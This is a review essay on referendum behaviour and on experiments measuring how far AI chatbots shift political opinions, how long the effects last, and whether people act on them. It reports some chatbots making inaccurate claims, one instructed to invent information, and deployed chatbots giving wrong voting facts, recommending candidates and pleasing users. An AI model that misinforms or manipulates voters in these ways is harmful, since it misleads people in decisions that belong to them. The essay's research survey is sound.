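Renwick's main explanation is that people who are unsure what a change would do prefer to keep what they know. A proposal may also sound attractive when a pollster first mentions it and raise doubts only later. In 2011, many British voters liked the idea of shaking up the political system after a scandal over politicians' expenses, but then worried about how the proposed voting system would work. Some early support in such polls may be the kind of improvised answer that Bishop and colleagues studied.

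The "yes" share can fall even if no "yes" supporters change their minds. Suppose a poll finds 45% for a proposal, 35% against and 20% undecided. Leaving out the undecided, as Renwick's figures do, puts "yes" on 56%. If everyone votes and three-quarters of the undecided choose "no", the result is a tie. That 6-point fall could have happened without a "no" campaign, so changes in the polls cannot be used to measure persuasion.

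A proposal can also lose support and still pass if it starts far enough ahead. *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums* (Fisher and Renwick, 2016), written on the eve of Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, questioned the common belief that they do. In 1999, however, Australians voted 54.9% to 45.1% against becoming a republic with a president chosen by parliament in place of the Queen. Higley and McAllister (2002) call the result puzzling in view of the opinion polls.

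By contrast, the deportation initiative in Switzerland seems to have done better in the vote than in the survey. In the week before the vote, 41% of decided voters in the control group said they would support it or had already done so, but it passed with 53%. The sample was small, and some supporters may have been unwilling to tell an interviewer their view. Most people also had firm opinions on the question, so a default for the unsure would have had less influence.

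Campaigns can sometimes overcome voters' preference for the status quo by making it seem risky. When European countries voted again on EU treaties they had rejected, supporters warned that another "no" could endanger their country's place in the Union. In Britain in 2016, Prime Minister David Cameron told people not to gamble with their children's future by leaving the EU. Daniel Hannan, who campaigned to leave, accepted that voters dislike risk but argued that staying was riskier. Anger can also outweigh caution, as when New Zealanders voted for electoral reform in 1992 against the advice of most politicians, knowing they would have a second chance to decide the following year.

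Low information therefore does not help both sides of a ballot measure equally. Opponents may only need to raise a doubt, which supporters then have to answer. The promoters of California's online betting proposal spent tens of millions of dollars but stopped campaigning in the final weeks, and the proposal lost heavily. This result does not measure persuasion, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the advertising. The guides mailed in Oregon are better evidence. They shifted votes in both directions and failed only on two measures that few households had read about, so they give no clear sign that "yes" votes were harder to win.

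## Experiments with AI persuaders on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Unlike a leaflet, which gives every voter the same few arguments, a chatbot can answer objections and keep adding facts for as long as someone will talk to it. If people are easier to persuade on questions they know little about, a chatbot should have more effect on an obscure ballot measure than on a presidential race. An early pair of experiments found a very large gap of this kind, but much of it disappears in a like-for-like comparison. Other experiments have found that chatbots also change opinions on policies people have heard about for years.

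### A presidential race and a vote on psychedelics

In the presidential experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots left people's preferences 2.9 points apart. According to Vargiu and Nai, each of the 2,306 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to be respectful and rely on facts.

The researchers ran a similar experiment on a 2024 ballot measure in Massachusetts that would have legalised and regulated some psychedelic drugs. They divided 501 people by their starting view and gave each group a different comparison.

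| Starting view | People | Comparison | Effect on support, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 99 | Chatbot in favour, against a control group | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| No extreme view | 193 | Chatbot in favour, against chatbot opposed | +22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strongly in favour | 209 | Chatbot opposed, against a control group | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The 22.7-point effect for psychedelics is nearly eight times the 2.9-point presidential effect, but it excludes everyone with a strong view. The presidential figure includes committed supporters of both candidates, many of whom were already near one end of the scale. The other two results for psychedelics compare one chatbot with a control group, so they are not comparable with either of those figures, which combine the effects of two opposing chatbots.

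We can roughly estimate the gap between the two chatbots across the whole Massachusetts sample by assuming that a chatbot has no effect on people who already strongly agree with it. The gap would then be 14.8 points among strong opponents, 22.7 among people without extreme views and 5.6 among strong supporters. The average, weighted by group size, is 14 points, with an interval from about 11 to 17. This is still almost five times the presidential effect, and it would be larger if the chatbots also strengthened the views of people who agreed with them.

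The sample was not typical of Massachusetts. It had twice as many strong supporters as strong opponents, whereas the state's voters rejected the measure. Opponents also moved about 9 points further than supporters, although the interval for this difference runs from about 0 to 19. Voters' tendency to default to "no" in referendums would suggest the opposite, that arguments against a change are more effective.

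The conversations changed opinions about the proposal much more than opinions about drugs. Among people without extreme views, the two groups finished 8.9 points apart on whether drugs in general should be legal and only 2.6 points apart on cannabis, a gap not clearly different from zero. This suggests that people can change their minds about a particular measure while keeping their broader views, as they may have done in the campaign on the abortion measure. It doesn't show that views on cannabis are hard to change, because the chatbots were not arguing about cannabis.

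### Larger effects in Canada and Poland

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and found larger effects than in the presidential race. The opposing chatbots moved preferences 10.0 points apart in Canada (interval 7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). Stated vote choice moved by similar amounts, 6 to 10 points depending on the candidate. Voters in both countries had also heard a great deal about the leading candidates and knew which parties backed them, so voters' knowledge and the party label do not seem to explain why the presidential effect was so small.

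These effects are more than three times the American one and not far below the roughly 14 points for psychedelics. The gap between Massachusetts and Canada is about 4 points, with an interval from about 0 to 8, so familiarity may have made little difference there, and the American presidential race looks like the exception.

One reason may be that American preferences were firmer. In the presidential experiment, a statistical model based mainly on people's earlier preferences explained 94% of the variation in their final ones, compared with about 80% for similar models in Canada and Poland. This is only a partial measure of attitude strength, because persuasion would also make earlier preferences worse predictors of later ones. But the difference in persuasion is too small to explain much of the gap.

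The conversations also differed in subject. In Canada and Poland, they were about the policy issue each participant considered most important. In the United States, some were about policy and others about the candidates' personalities. The American results imply effects of roughly 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personality, so subject explains a small part of the difference between the countries.

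Another possibility is that some of the candidates were less familiar. Mark Carney had become Canada's prime minister only weeks before the election, and Karol Nawrocki was a newcomer to national elections in Poland. Their main opponents, Pierre Poilievre and Rafał Trzaskowski, were well known. Comparing two opposing chatbots can't show whether people changed their minds about the newcomer or the established politician. The Canadian and Polish experiments also came later, so improvements in the AI models may have contributed.

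### Testing familiarity and opinion strength

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, deliberately chose topics that few people would know. They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans about two of four subjects: multifamily housing, the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against trafficking in illegally taken wildlife), covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end) and unilateralism in foreign policy. Participants then talked with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, instructed to take a liberal, conservative or neutral position. Nobody told them that the model might be biased.

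The biased chatbots usually moved people in the intended direction. On the two topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative chatbot made both Democrats and Republicans much less favourable than the neutral one did, with about four times the odds of a more conservative shift. The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on these topics, because the neutral chatbot had already made people more supportive. On an obscure question, even a neutral explanation may give people their first reason to like a proposal, so a control conversation can change opinions too.

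This experiment shows that a chatbot can influence opinions on obscure questions. It doesn't show that obscurity makes people easier to influence, because it had no comparable group discussing familiar topics. The results were the same among only the people who said they had no prior knowledge, but that doesn't tell us how people with a lot of knowledge would have reacted.

The participants also divided a city's budget between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, which are much more familiar subjects. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. But budget shares and answers on a seven-point scale have no common unit, so it is impossible to say which task produced the greater change.

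*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment that tested whether GPT-4 had less effect on topics people felt more strongly about. In the experiment, 900 Americans debated either the model or another person for ten minutes. The researchers assigned the topic and the side each participant defended. They grouped the topics into low, medium and high strength, based on how far an earlier set of respondents was from neutral on average.

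When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and party, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 81% higher than in debates between two people. The increase was statistically significant for low- and medium-strength topics but not for high-strength ones, where the estimate was a 64% increase, with an interval from a 15% decrease to a 216% increase. That estimate may be less precise, so its lack of significance does not show that strong opinions protected people. Researchers would have to test the difference between the groups directly. An alternative analysis that Salvi and colleagues had planned in advance found significant effects at all three levels of topic strength.

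Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The experiment compared GPT-4 with human opponents, so it measured the model's advantage over them, not how much people could be persuaded on each topic. Extreme average answers are also a poor measure of how firmly individuals hold their opinions.

In the most direct test of familiarity, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*) showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four debated health issues. The results pages had an AI-generated summary of the benefits, one of the harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes towards the summary's conclusion.

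Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who were less familiar with the issue. Their average effect on attitudes was 0.38 scale points, and this shrank by 0.19 points for each one-point increase in self-rated familiarity. People's stated intentions showed a similar pattern, but their support for related policies showed no clear one. Familiarity made no detectable difference to the effect of harm summaries on attitudes or policy support. Harm summaries may have had more effect on the intentions of people who were more familiar with the issue, but the evidence is weak.

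If lack of knowledge made people generally easier to persuade, both kinds of summary should have worked better on people who knew little. One explanation for the mixed result is that people who knew an issue well already viewed it favourably, which would have left them little room to become more positive and plenty to become more negative. Xu and colleagues measured familiarity but did not randomly assign it, so other differences between participants could also explain the result. The summaries were also fixed texts, and a conversation might have a different effect.

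### Persuasion on familiar policies

The largest study of AI persuasion, by Hackenburg and colleagues, covered 707 ordinary policy questions on subjects such as healthcare, immigration, taxation and the cost of living. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 AI models. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the chatbot's position. The second figure is almost the same as the 14.8 points for strong opponents of the psychedelics measure.

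AI can also persuade people without a conversation. A single 200-word message written by the AI moved opinion by about 7 points, though conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) also found that written AI messages changed attitudes on divisive American policies, including a ban on assault weapons and a carbon tax.

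Newer models have larger effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ten UK policy stances. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI moved opinion by 13.9 points. World-class competitive debaters moved it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. None of the 275 human persuaders in the main comparison had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

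To make these studies comparable, the table shows the estimated effect of a chatbot that argues for one side. Where researchers compared two opposing chatbots, the estimate is half the difference between their results, which assumes that both were equally persuasive.

| Question | Approximate effect of one chatbot (points) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 1.4 | Half of 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election | 5 | Half of 10.0 |
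| Polish presidential election | 5 | Half of 9.9 |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure | 7 | Half of the rough whole-sample figure of 14 |
| UK policies, 2025 study | 9.4 | Comparison with a control group |
| UK policies, 2026 study | 13.9 | Comparison with a control group |

The psychedelics measure no longer stands out, since its effect is smaller than those for UK policies, many of which concern familiar subjects. The UK conversations were longer, and the 2026 study used better models and a prompt that had worked well before, so the table can't show that opinions on familiar policies are easier to change. But it doesn't support the idea that AI persuasion depends on people knowing little about the subject.

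The clearest divide is between candidates and policies. An opinion of a candidate combines views on many subjects, so someone can accept an argument about healthcare and still prefer the other candidate. Broockman and Kalla's messages about Trump's record had the same limitation. But a chatbot arguing for a single policy addresses the whole question people have to answer.

Party labels might also explain the divide, since the participants rating a policy did not have to choose between parties. But chatbots can change opinions even when people know where the parties stand. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. They tested persuasion on two long-running disputes between Democrats and Republicans: whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and whether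 immigrants without legal status should pay the lower university fees charged to state residents.

In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points and opposition to the higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. These are changes in the share of people who took that side, so they can't be compared directly with movements on a 0–100 scale. A short campaign video about the fees had an effect of 13.5 points. For the minimum wage, the researchers used an earlier study of a campaign video to estimate an effect of 5.9 points. People were therefore fairly easy to persuade on these questions even without AI.

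The proposal on university fees is probably less familiar than the minimum wage, and the chatbots had a larger effect on it in the first experiment. But they argued for one proposal and against the other, so the difference may not be due to familiarity. In the second experiment, they argued in both directions, always against the participant's existing view, and the gap between the issues was much smaller. The most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an effect of 19.3 points on fees and 16.7 on the minimum wage. For Grok 4, the least persuasive, the figures were 12.0 and 10.7. The estimates for fees are very uncertain, so the true effect on fees could be larger or smaller than the effect on the minimum wage.

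### How much knowledge matters within an issue

Comparing people who know different amounts about the same policy avoids some of the problems of comparing different questions. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about an issue before the conversation. The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders by 7.0 points among people with relatively little knowledge and by 5.4 points among people with relatively high knowledge, a statistically clear but modest difference.

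These figures describe the AI's advantage over human persuaders, not its total effect. The advantage would not change if knowledge reduced the effects of both by the same number of points, but if knowledge reduced both by the same proportion, the advantage would shrink by that proportion, about 23% here. The Bayesian account predicts a proportional reduction when people place less weight on new information, so the result is compatible with knowledge offering some protection, though not enough to make informed people hard to persuade.

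People's initial views made more difference. The AI's advantage was 8.7 points among those who started out less favourable to its position and 3.7 among those who started out more favourable. Some of this gap probably arose because the less favourable group had more room to move.

The ten policies were also probably not typical, because the debaters had voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively. Every other group then used the same stances. Letting the debaters choose gave the human persuaders a fair chance, but it may have excluded the questions on which opinions are hardest to change. Ten issues are too few to show how persuasion varies with familiarity.

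### The UK issues one by one

The 2025 UK study included hundreds of policy stances, enough to compare familiar and unfamiliar questions properly, but no one appears to have published such an analysis. The closest is *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), for which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr needed policies on which a chatbot would be persuasive. They ranked 688 stances by the effects in the UK study and selected 60, four from each of 15 policy areas.

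The selected stances had earlier persuasive effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points, after small adjustments for how extreme people's initial agreement was and for near-duplicate wording. Even the lowest-ranked stance had a larger effect than about two-thirds of the full set. Strong effects therefore occurred in every policy area, including prominent ones. But the researchers chose the same number of stances from each area, so their list can't show where strong effects were most common.

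The top of the range is probably too high, because picking the largest estimates favours stances that happened to do well by chance. Each stance had only around a hundred conversations, and people's responses vary a lot, so each estimate has a standard error of at least 2 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr then tested the 60 stances on 1,500 people with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Among the 509 who saw no label or warning about the chatbot, opinion moved by an average of 12.6 points from before to after the conversation. Allowing for people's starting views, the differences between stances had an estimated standard deviation of only 2.6 points. Opinion was therefore about equally easy to move on most of these policies, though the researchers had already excluded those where it was hardest to move.

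Their participants did not seem to care much about the policies. On 0–100 scales, they rated the importance of their assigned issue at about 43 and their confidence in their opinion at about 63. A familiar subject such as taxation includes many specific proposals that people have hardly considered. The large effects in the UK data may therefore be partly due to weak opinions, even on familiar subjects.

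Researchers could test this with the existing data by having a separate group of people rate how familiar each stance is, then comparing those ratings with the size of the persuasion effects. With 688 stances, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.11. With only Tappin's 34 issues, the correlation would need to be about 0.46 to give them the same chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also recorded how important some participants considered an issue and how confident they felt about it. The models used this information to tailor their arguments, which added less than half a point to persuasion on average. The same measures could also help separate familiarity from attitude strength.

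### The number of factual claims

AI models seem to persuade largely by giving people a lot of information. In the 2025 study, the researchers tested eight sets of instructions, including storytelling, appeals to moral values, and a focus on facts and evidence. The focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

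The 2026 experiments tested this explanation by restricting one version of the AI to the length and speed of a human debater's messages. The unrestricted AI replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The restricted version made about 12 and was 4.2 points less persuasive, which left it level with debaters who had practised against the AI. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

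Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. But the number of claims is not the whole explanation. The trained debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12 claims per conversation, although the reported increase after training suggests the debaters made only about five. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the claims.

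Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts and evidence. The chatbots' persuasive effect fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland made no clear difference. However, Chen and colleagues point out that forbidding facts may make a model argue badly in other ways.

Their own results are harder to reconcile with the information explanation. They used the same fact-based instructions as the 2025 UK study and found no overall benefit. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more explicit sources and numbers were also no more persuasive.

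Newer models may offer so many facts by default that asking for more would add little. Chen and colleagues also rated the prominence of sources and numbers from 1 to 5, which is different from counting claims. Their strongest predictor of persuasion was whether the chatbot suggested an action, such as contacting a representative. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest this to someone it has already convinced, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

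An AI's claims do not have to be true to persuade people. When the 2025 researchers told GPT-4o to focus on information, one version of the model made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. False claims were not especially persuasive. Telling another model to invent information made it slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change.

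### When people cannot check the claims

Because claims matter to persuasion, familiarity with an issue might protect people less from a chatbot than from a leaflet. Someone who follows a policy closely may already know the three facts in a leaflet, but is unlikely to know all 37 claims in a conversation. A person who knows little should still learn more from each claim, unless they lack the background to follow the argument.

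Knowledge also helps people notice mistakes. Participants in the 2026 experiments were very bad at this. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An obscure ballot measure may also get little news coverage that could correct a false impression later.

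People can sometimes resist a chatbot's persuasion by considering its purpose instead of its facts. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told some participants that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and showed them those instructions, its effect fell from 12.6 points to 6.3. A label saying only that the content was AI-generated made no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. In Bayesian terms, learning the chatbot's purpose lowers people's estimate of its reliability, even if they cannot check its claims.

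A question can be obscure to voters but not to an AI model. Few people in Massachusetts may have read research on psychedelic drugs, but a model can draw its arguments from a large literature. The topics in Fisher and colleagues' experiment were similar. Four in five participants began by asking what the topic was, and GPT-3.5 could answer because laws such as the Lacey Act have been public for more than a century.

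A measure on the boundaries of a rural water district is different because a model may have seen almost no text about it. The model might then make fewer specific claims and be less persuasive, or it might invent claims, and people would be unlikely to notice. A campaign could avoid both problems by giving the model a detailed briefing, though the campaign would decide what went into it. A model with web search could find some of the information itself.

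The UK experiments provide little evidence about such questions. The researchers used GPT-4o to write roughly half of the original policy stances and to remove overly Britain-specific topics from the other half. The remaining stances covered a broad set of national issues about which a language model probably had plenty of information. A better test would include local proposals unfamiliar to both voters and models, and would vary whether the model receives a reliable briefing. Comparing the number of claims, their accuracy and the change in opinion would show whether the model's lack of information limits its influence or only makes its claims less accurate.

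## From experiment to vote: exposure, persistence and action

In the AI experiments, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot and usually asked for their opinions as soon as the conversation ended. A campaign first has to get voters into a conversation. The change of opinion then has to last until they vote, and they have to act on it.

### Voters who ask a chatbot

Some voters seek out chatbots for help with their ballots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots to research down-ballot races with little news coverage, compare candidates for governor and check viral claims. In a Pew Research Center survey published in June 2026, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and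 about 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, said they used them to search for information. That includes information of every kind, so the share who asked about their ballot was probably much smaller.

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported the day before the election that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. A mistake about the rules could keep someone from voting, and a recommendation could decide their choice. Participants in the UK experiments rarely noticed false claims, and someone asking about a race they have never heard of has even less to check the answer against.

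People who ask a chatbot about a political question because they know little about it may be unusually easy to influence, as both the Bayesian account and Zaller's predict. They are unsure, they probably trust a source they chose themselves, and asking exposes them to political messages that would otherwise not reach them. They may also ask with the ballot in front of them, which leaves no time for the effect to fade or for a rival campaign to reply.

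However, the chatbots in the experiments had instructions to argue for one side, and the ones that voters consult usually don't. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary chatbots can still shift political views, but the direction of the shift may depend on the user. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select facts that reinforce a user's existing leaning, making them more confident without teaching them much. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". If chatbots mainly strengthen existing leanings, they will change few votes between well-known candidates. In an obscure race, the voter may have no leaning, and their choice then depends on which facts the chatbot finds and how it matches them to the values the voter describes.

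Those facts can be lopsided even if the chatbot has no political bias. When Johnson asked about immigration in West Virginia's Senate race, ChatGPT listed several positions of the incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito. Less detail was available on the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and ChatGPT did not guess that she held the usual Democratic views. This is more honest than inventing positions, but it leaves the voter judging one candidate on her record and the other on very little. The problem is probably worse in races for county offices.

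### Getting people into a conversation

A campaign that wants to use a persuasive chatbot has to find people willing to talk to it. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that audience size usually matters more than how persuasive a message is, because audience size varies far more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Likewise, in the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the most persuasive AI model had only about 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive.

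Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure the exposure problem directly. They bought advertisements on Meta's social media platforms that invited people to chat with an AI. They also worked out what it would cost to recruit people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and to show people a video advertisement on YouTube instead. They calculated the cost of persuading one person from their own experiment on lower university fees for immigrants without legal status, in which a chatbot and a video each raised support by about 5 points, measured a month later.

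| Way of reaching people | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded | People persuaded at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement for an unpaid chat | $3.68 | $74 | No estimate |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000, if half of American adults saw it |
| Chat through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500, if all its American users took part |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

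The chatbot looks cheaper than the video, but this result depends on treating the two differently. The researchers assumed that the video would have 1% of its survey effect in real life, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate, 14%, would cut the video's cost to about $7 per person persuaded. The researchers made no such reduction for the chatbot, although their transcripts suggested that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. The 1% figure isn't unreasonable, since it matches the gap between survey and field results for down-ballot advertisements in 2020. But a fair comparison would also have to reduce the chatbot's effect, and nobody has measured by how much.

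The evidence on reach is stronger. Only 73 (0.9%) of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The 2025 finding that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements is out of date, because newer models did better in Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests. Doubling a chatbot's effect would halve the cost of each person persuaded but would not make more people click on the advertisement.

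Low response rates are less of an obstacle for a company whose chatbot millions of people already consult. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers could influence contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also note that political campaigns reportedly use AI to text with voters, which avoids the need for an advertisement. But the typical conversation in their policy experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people are likely to spend that long on an unsolicited text exchange.

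### How quickly campaign effects fade

Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured the effect of early campaign contact soon afterwards and again near or after the election. In three of them, researchers also tested the same kind of contact late in the campaign. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Contest and method | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured late | Late contact |
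|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Ohio Senate seat, canvassing | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | Not tested |

The precision-weighted average effect was about 4.1 points in the early measurements and −0.1 in the later ones, with an interval for the later average from about −2.2 to 1.9. At least half of the effect had therefore probably disappeared. But these studies can't rule out that a third of it survived, because a third would be about 1.4 points, which is inside the interval.

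The Ohio canvassers also discussed the presidential race on the same visits, in late August and early September of 2016, but had an estimated effect of only about half a point on that race. This fits the idea that people are easier to persuade about less familiar candidates, although the Senate effect did not last long enough to win votes. A canvass about the same Senate race in May and June had no detectable immediate effect, which shows that early contact doesn't always work even at first.

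Kalla and Broockman count all four contests as general elections. They found no study that contacted voters early in a primary or ballot-measure campaign, so they could not test their prediction that effects there would be larger but would still fade somewhat. The Philadelphia primary canvass comes closest, but its estimate about five weeks later was too imprecise to show whether the effect had lasted. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) describes the Texas advertisements as part of a primary campaign. If that is correct, the Texas study is the only one of the four on a contest without a party label, and its effect disappeared within a week.

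Hill and colleagues estimated how quickly the effects of television advertising fade, using differences in when and where campaigns bought airtime. They matched daily advertising records to interviews with about 12,000 people during the 2000 presidential campaign. An advertisement that aired on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. The effect took about four days to fall by half, though estimates ranged from 2 to 11 days depending on the formula.

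The researchers estimated that 5 to 10% of the effect was left after six weeks, whereas a constant four-day half-life would leave less than 0.1%. They suggest that people respond to messages in two ways. Most people don't think much about an advertisement and, when asked for their opinion, answer with whatever they can remember, so the effect disappears when they forget the message. A minority think about the message as they hear it and adjust their overall opinion of the candidate, and they keep that opinion even after forgetting the reason for it. The overall effect would then fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

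A long conversation with a chatbot demands more thought than a 30-second advertisement, so this account predicts that more of its effect should last.

### What remains after a conversation with AI

Several researchers have contacted participants again after AI persuasion experiments.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | One month | About a third |
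| UK policies, 2025 study | One month | 36–42% |
| US immigration policy, average agreement | Five weeks | 57% |
| US immigration policy, share in favour of lower fees | Five weeks | About 40% |
| UK policies, 2026 study | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The two rows on immigration come from the same experiment by Chen and colleagues, so the share of the effect left depends partly on how researchers measure opinion. Average agreement with three policies fell from 0.363 scale points above the control group to 0.206. The share of people in favour of lower fees fell proportionally more, from about 13 percentage points above the control group to about 5. Some people may have moved back from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" while remaining more favourable than before, and the share in favour would count this as a complete loss. That share is usually the more relevant measure for a campaign.

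The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments comparing AI with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI had originally moved opinion by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not clearly different from zero. An AI conversation can therefore have a small effect that lasts most of a year, but AI's advantage over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points by then.

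AI's remaining effect was larger than that of human persuaders, but so was its initial effect, and the shares left, 14% for AI and 5% for humans, are too uncertain to show whether opinions formed with a chatbot last longer. In the immigration experiment, the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher kept almost the same share of their effects. These results may differ from the rapid fading of television advertisements because of the subject or the method of measurement. The AI experiments in the table mostly concerned policies, and the researchers did not arrange for the other side to reply.

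*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes two possible reasons why effects fade. People may forget what they learned, or they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted and stopped once that pressure had passed. In the second case, some of the lost effect was never persuasion. As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, an effect that lasts ten months is unlikely to come entirely from a wish to please the researchers, but its persistence doesn't show how much of the original 12.9 points came from that wish.

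### Do weakly held opinions fade faster?

People who have thought little about a question may forget what a chatbot told them about it. They could then return to having no view, or take a new one from the next message they see. But voters may see no further messages about an obscure ballot measure, so even a weakly held opinion could last because nobody challenges it.

The Bayesian account predicts that a message's effect fades only when people receive new information, and that an equally strong opposing message would cancel the whole effect, however sure people are. If weak opinions fade faster even without an opposing message, forgetting must be part of the explanation.

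The most relevant evidence comes from Hill and colleagues, who repeated their analysis with 3,002 people during the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House. Voters usually know less about the candidates in these races than in a presidential race. Advertisements seemed to have a larger immediate effect than in the 2000 presidential election, but its half-life was only one or two days, and they found no long-term effect. This is what we would expect if weaker opinions fade faster. However, few of the 2006 campaigns advertised much in the early weeks, which made any lasting effect hard to detect. The difference in immediate effects was also not statistically significant, and the two surveys used different methods.

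They also cite an experiment on urban growth by Chong and Druckman, in which most of the effect of strong arguments had faded after 21 days. The exception was a small group who scored highest on a test of how much people enjoy thinking hard. This supports the idea that effort makes opinions last. But someone can enjoy thinking and still have a weak opinion about urban growth, so the experiment doesn't test whether weak opinions fade faster.

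None of these studies measured how firmly people held an opinion before the message and then compared how much of the effect lasted among those with firmer and weaker opinions. The ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues could not settle the matter even with such a measure, because its remaining effect of 1.9 points has a standard error of about 0.7. With participants split into two equal groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 4 points or more, twice the whole remaining effect. A follow-up after a week or a month would have more of the effect left to compare.

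### From opinion to action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Its two experiments included 14,779 British adults. After a conversation averaging seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

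Persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave an extra 8 pence, or 4.9% of their bonus, to the organisation behind the petition. In the second, they were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a donation to that organisation instead of another charity.

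The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effects on support for the petition and on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

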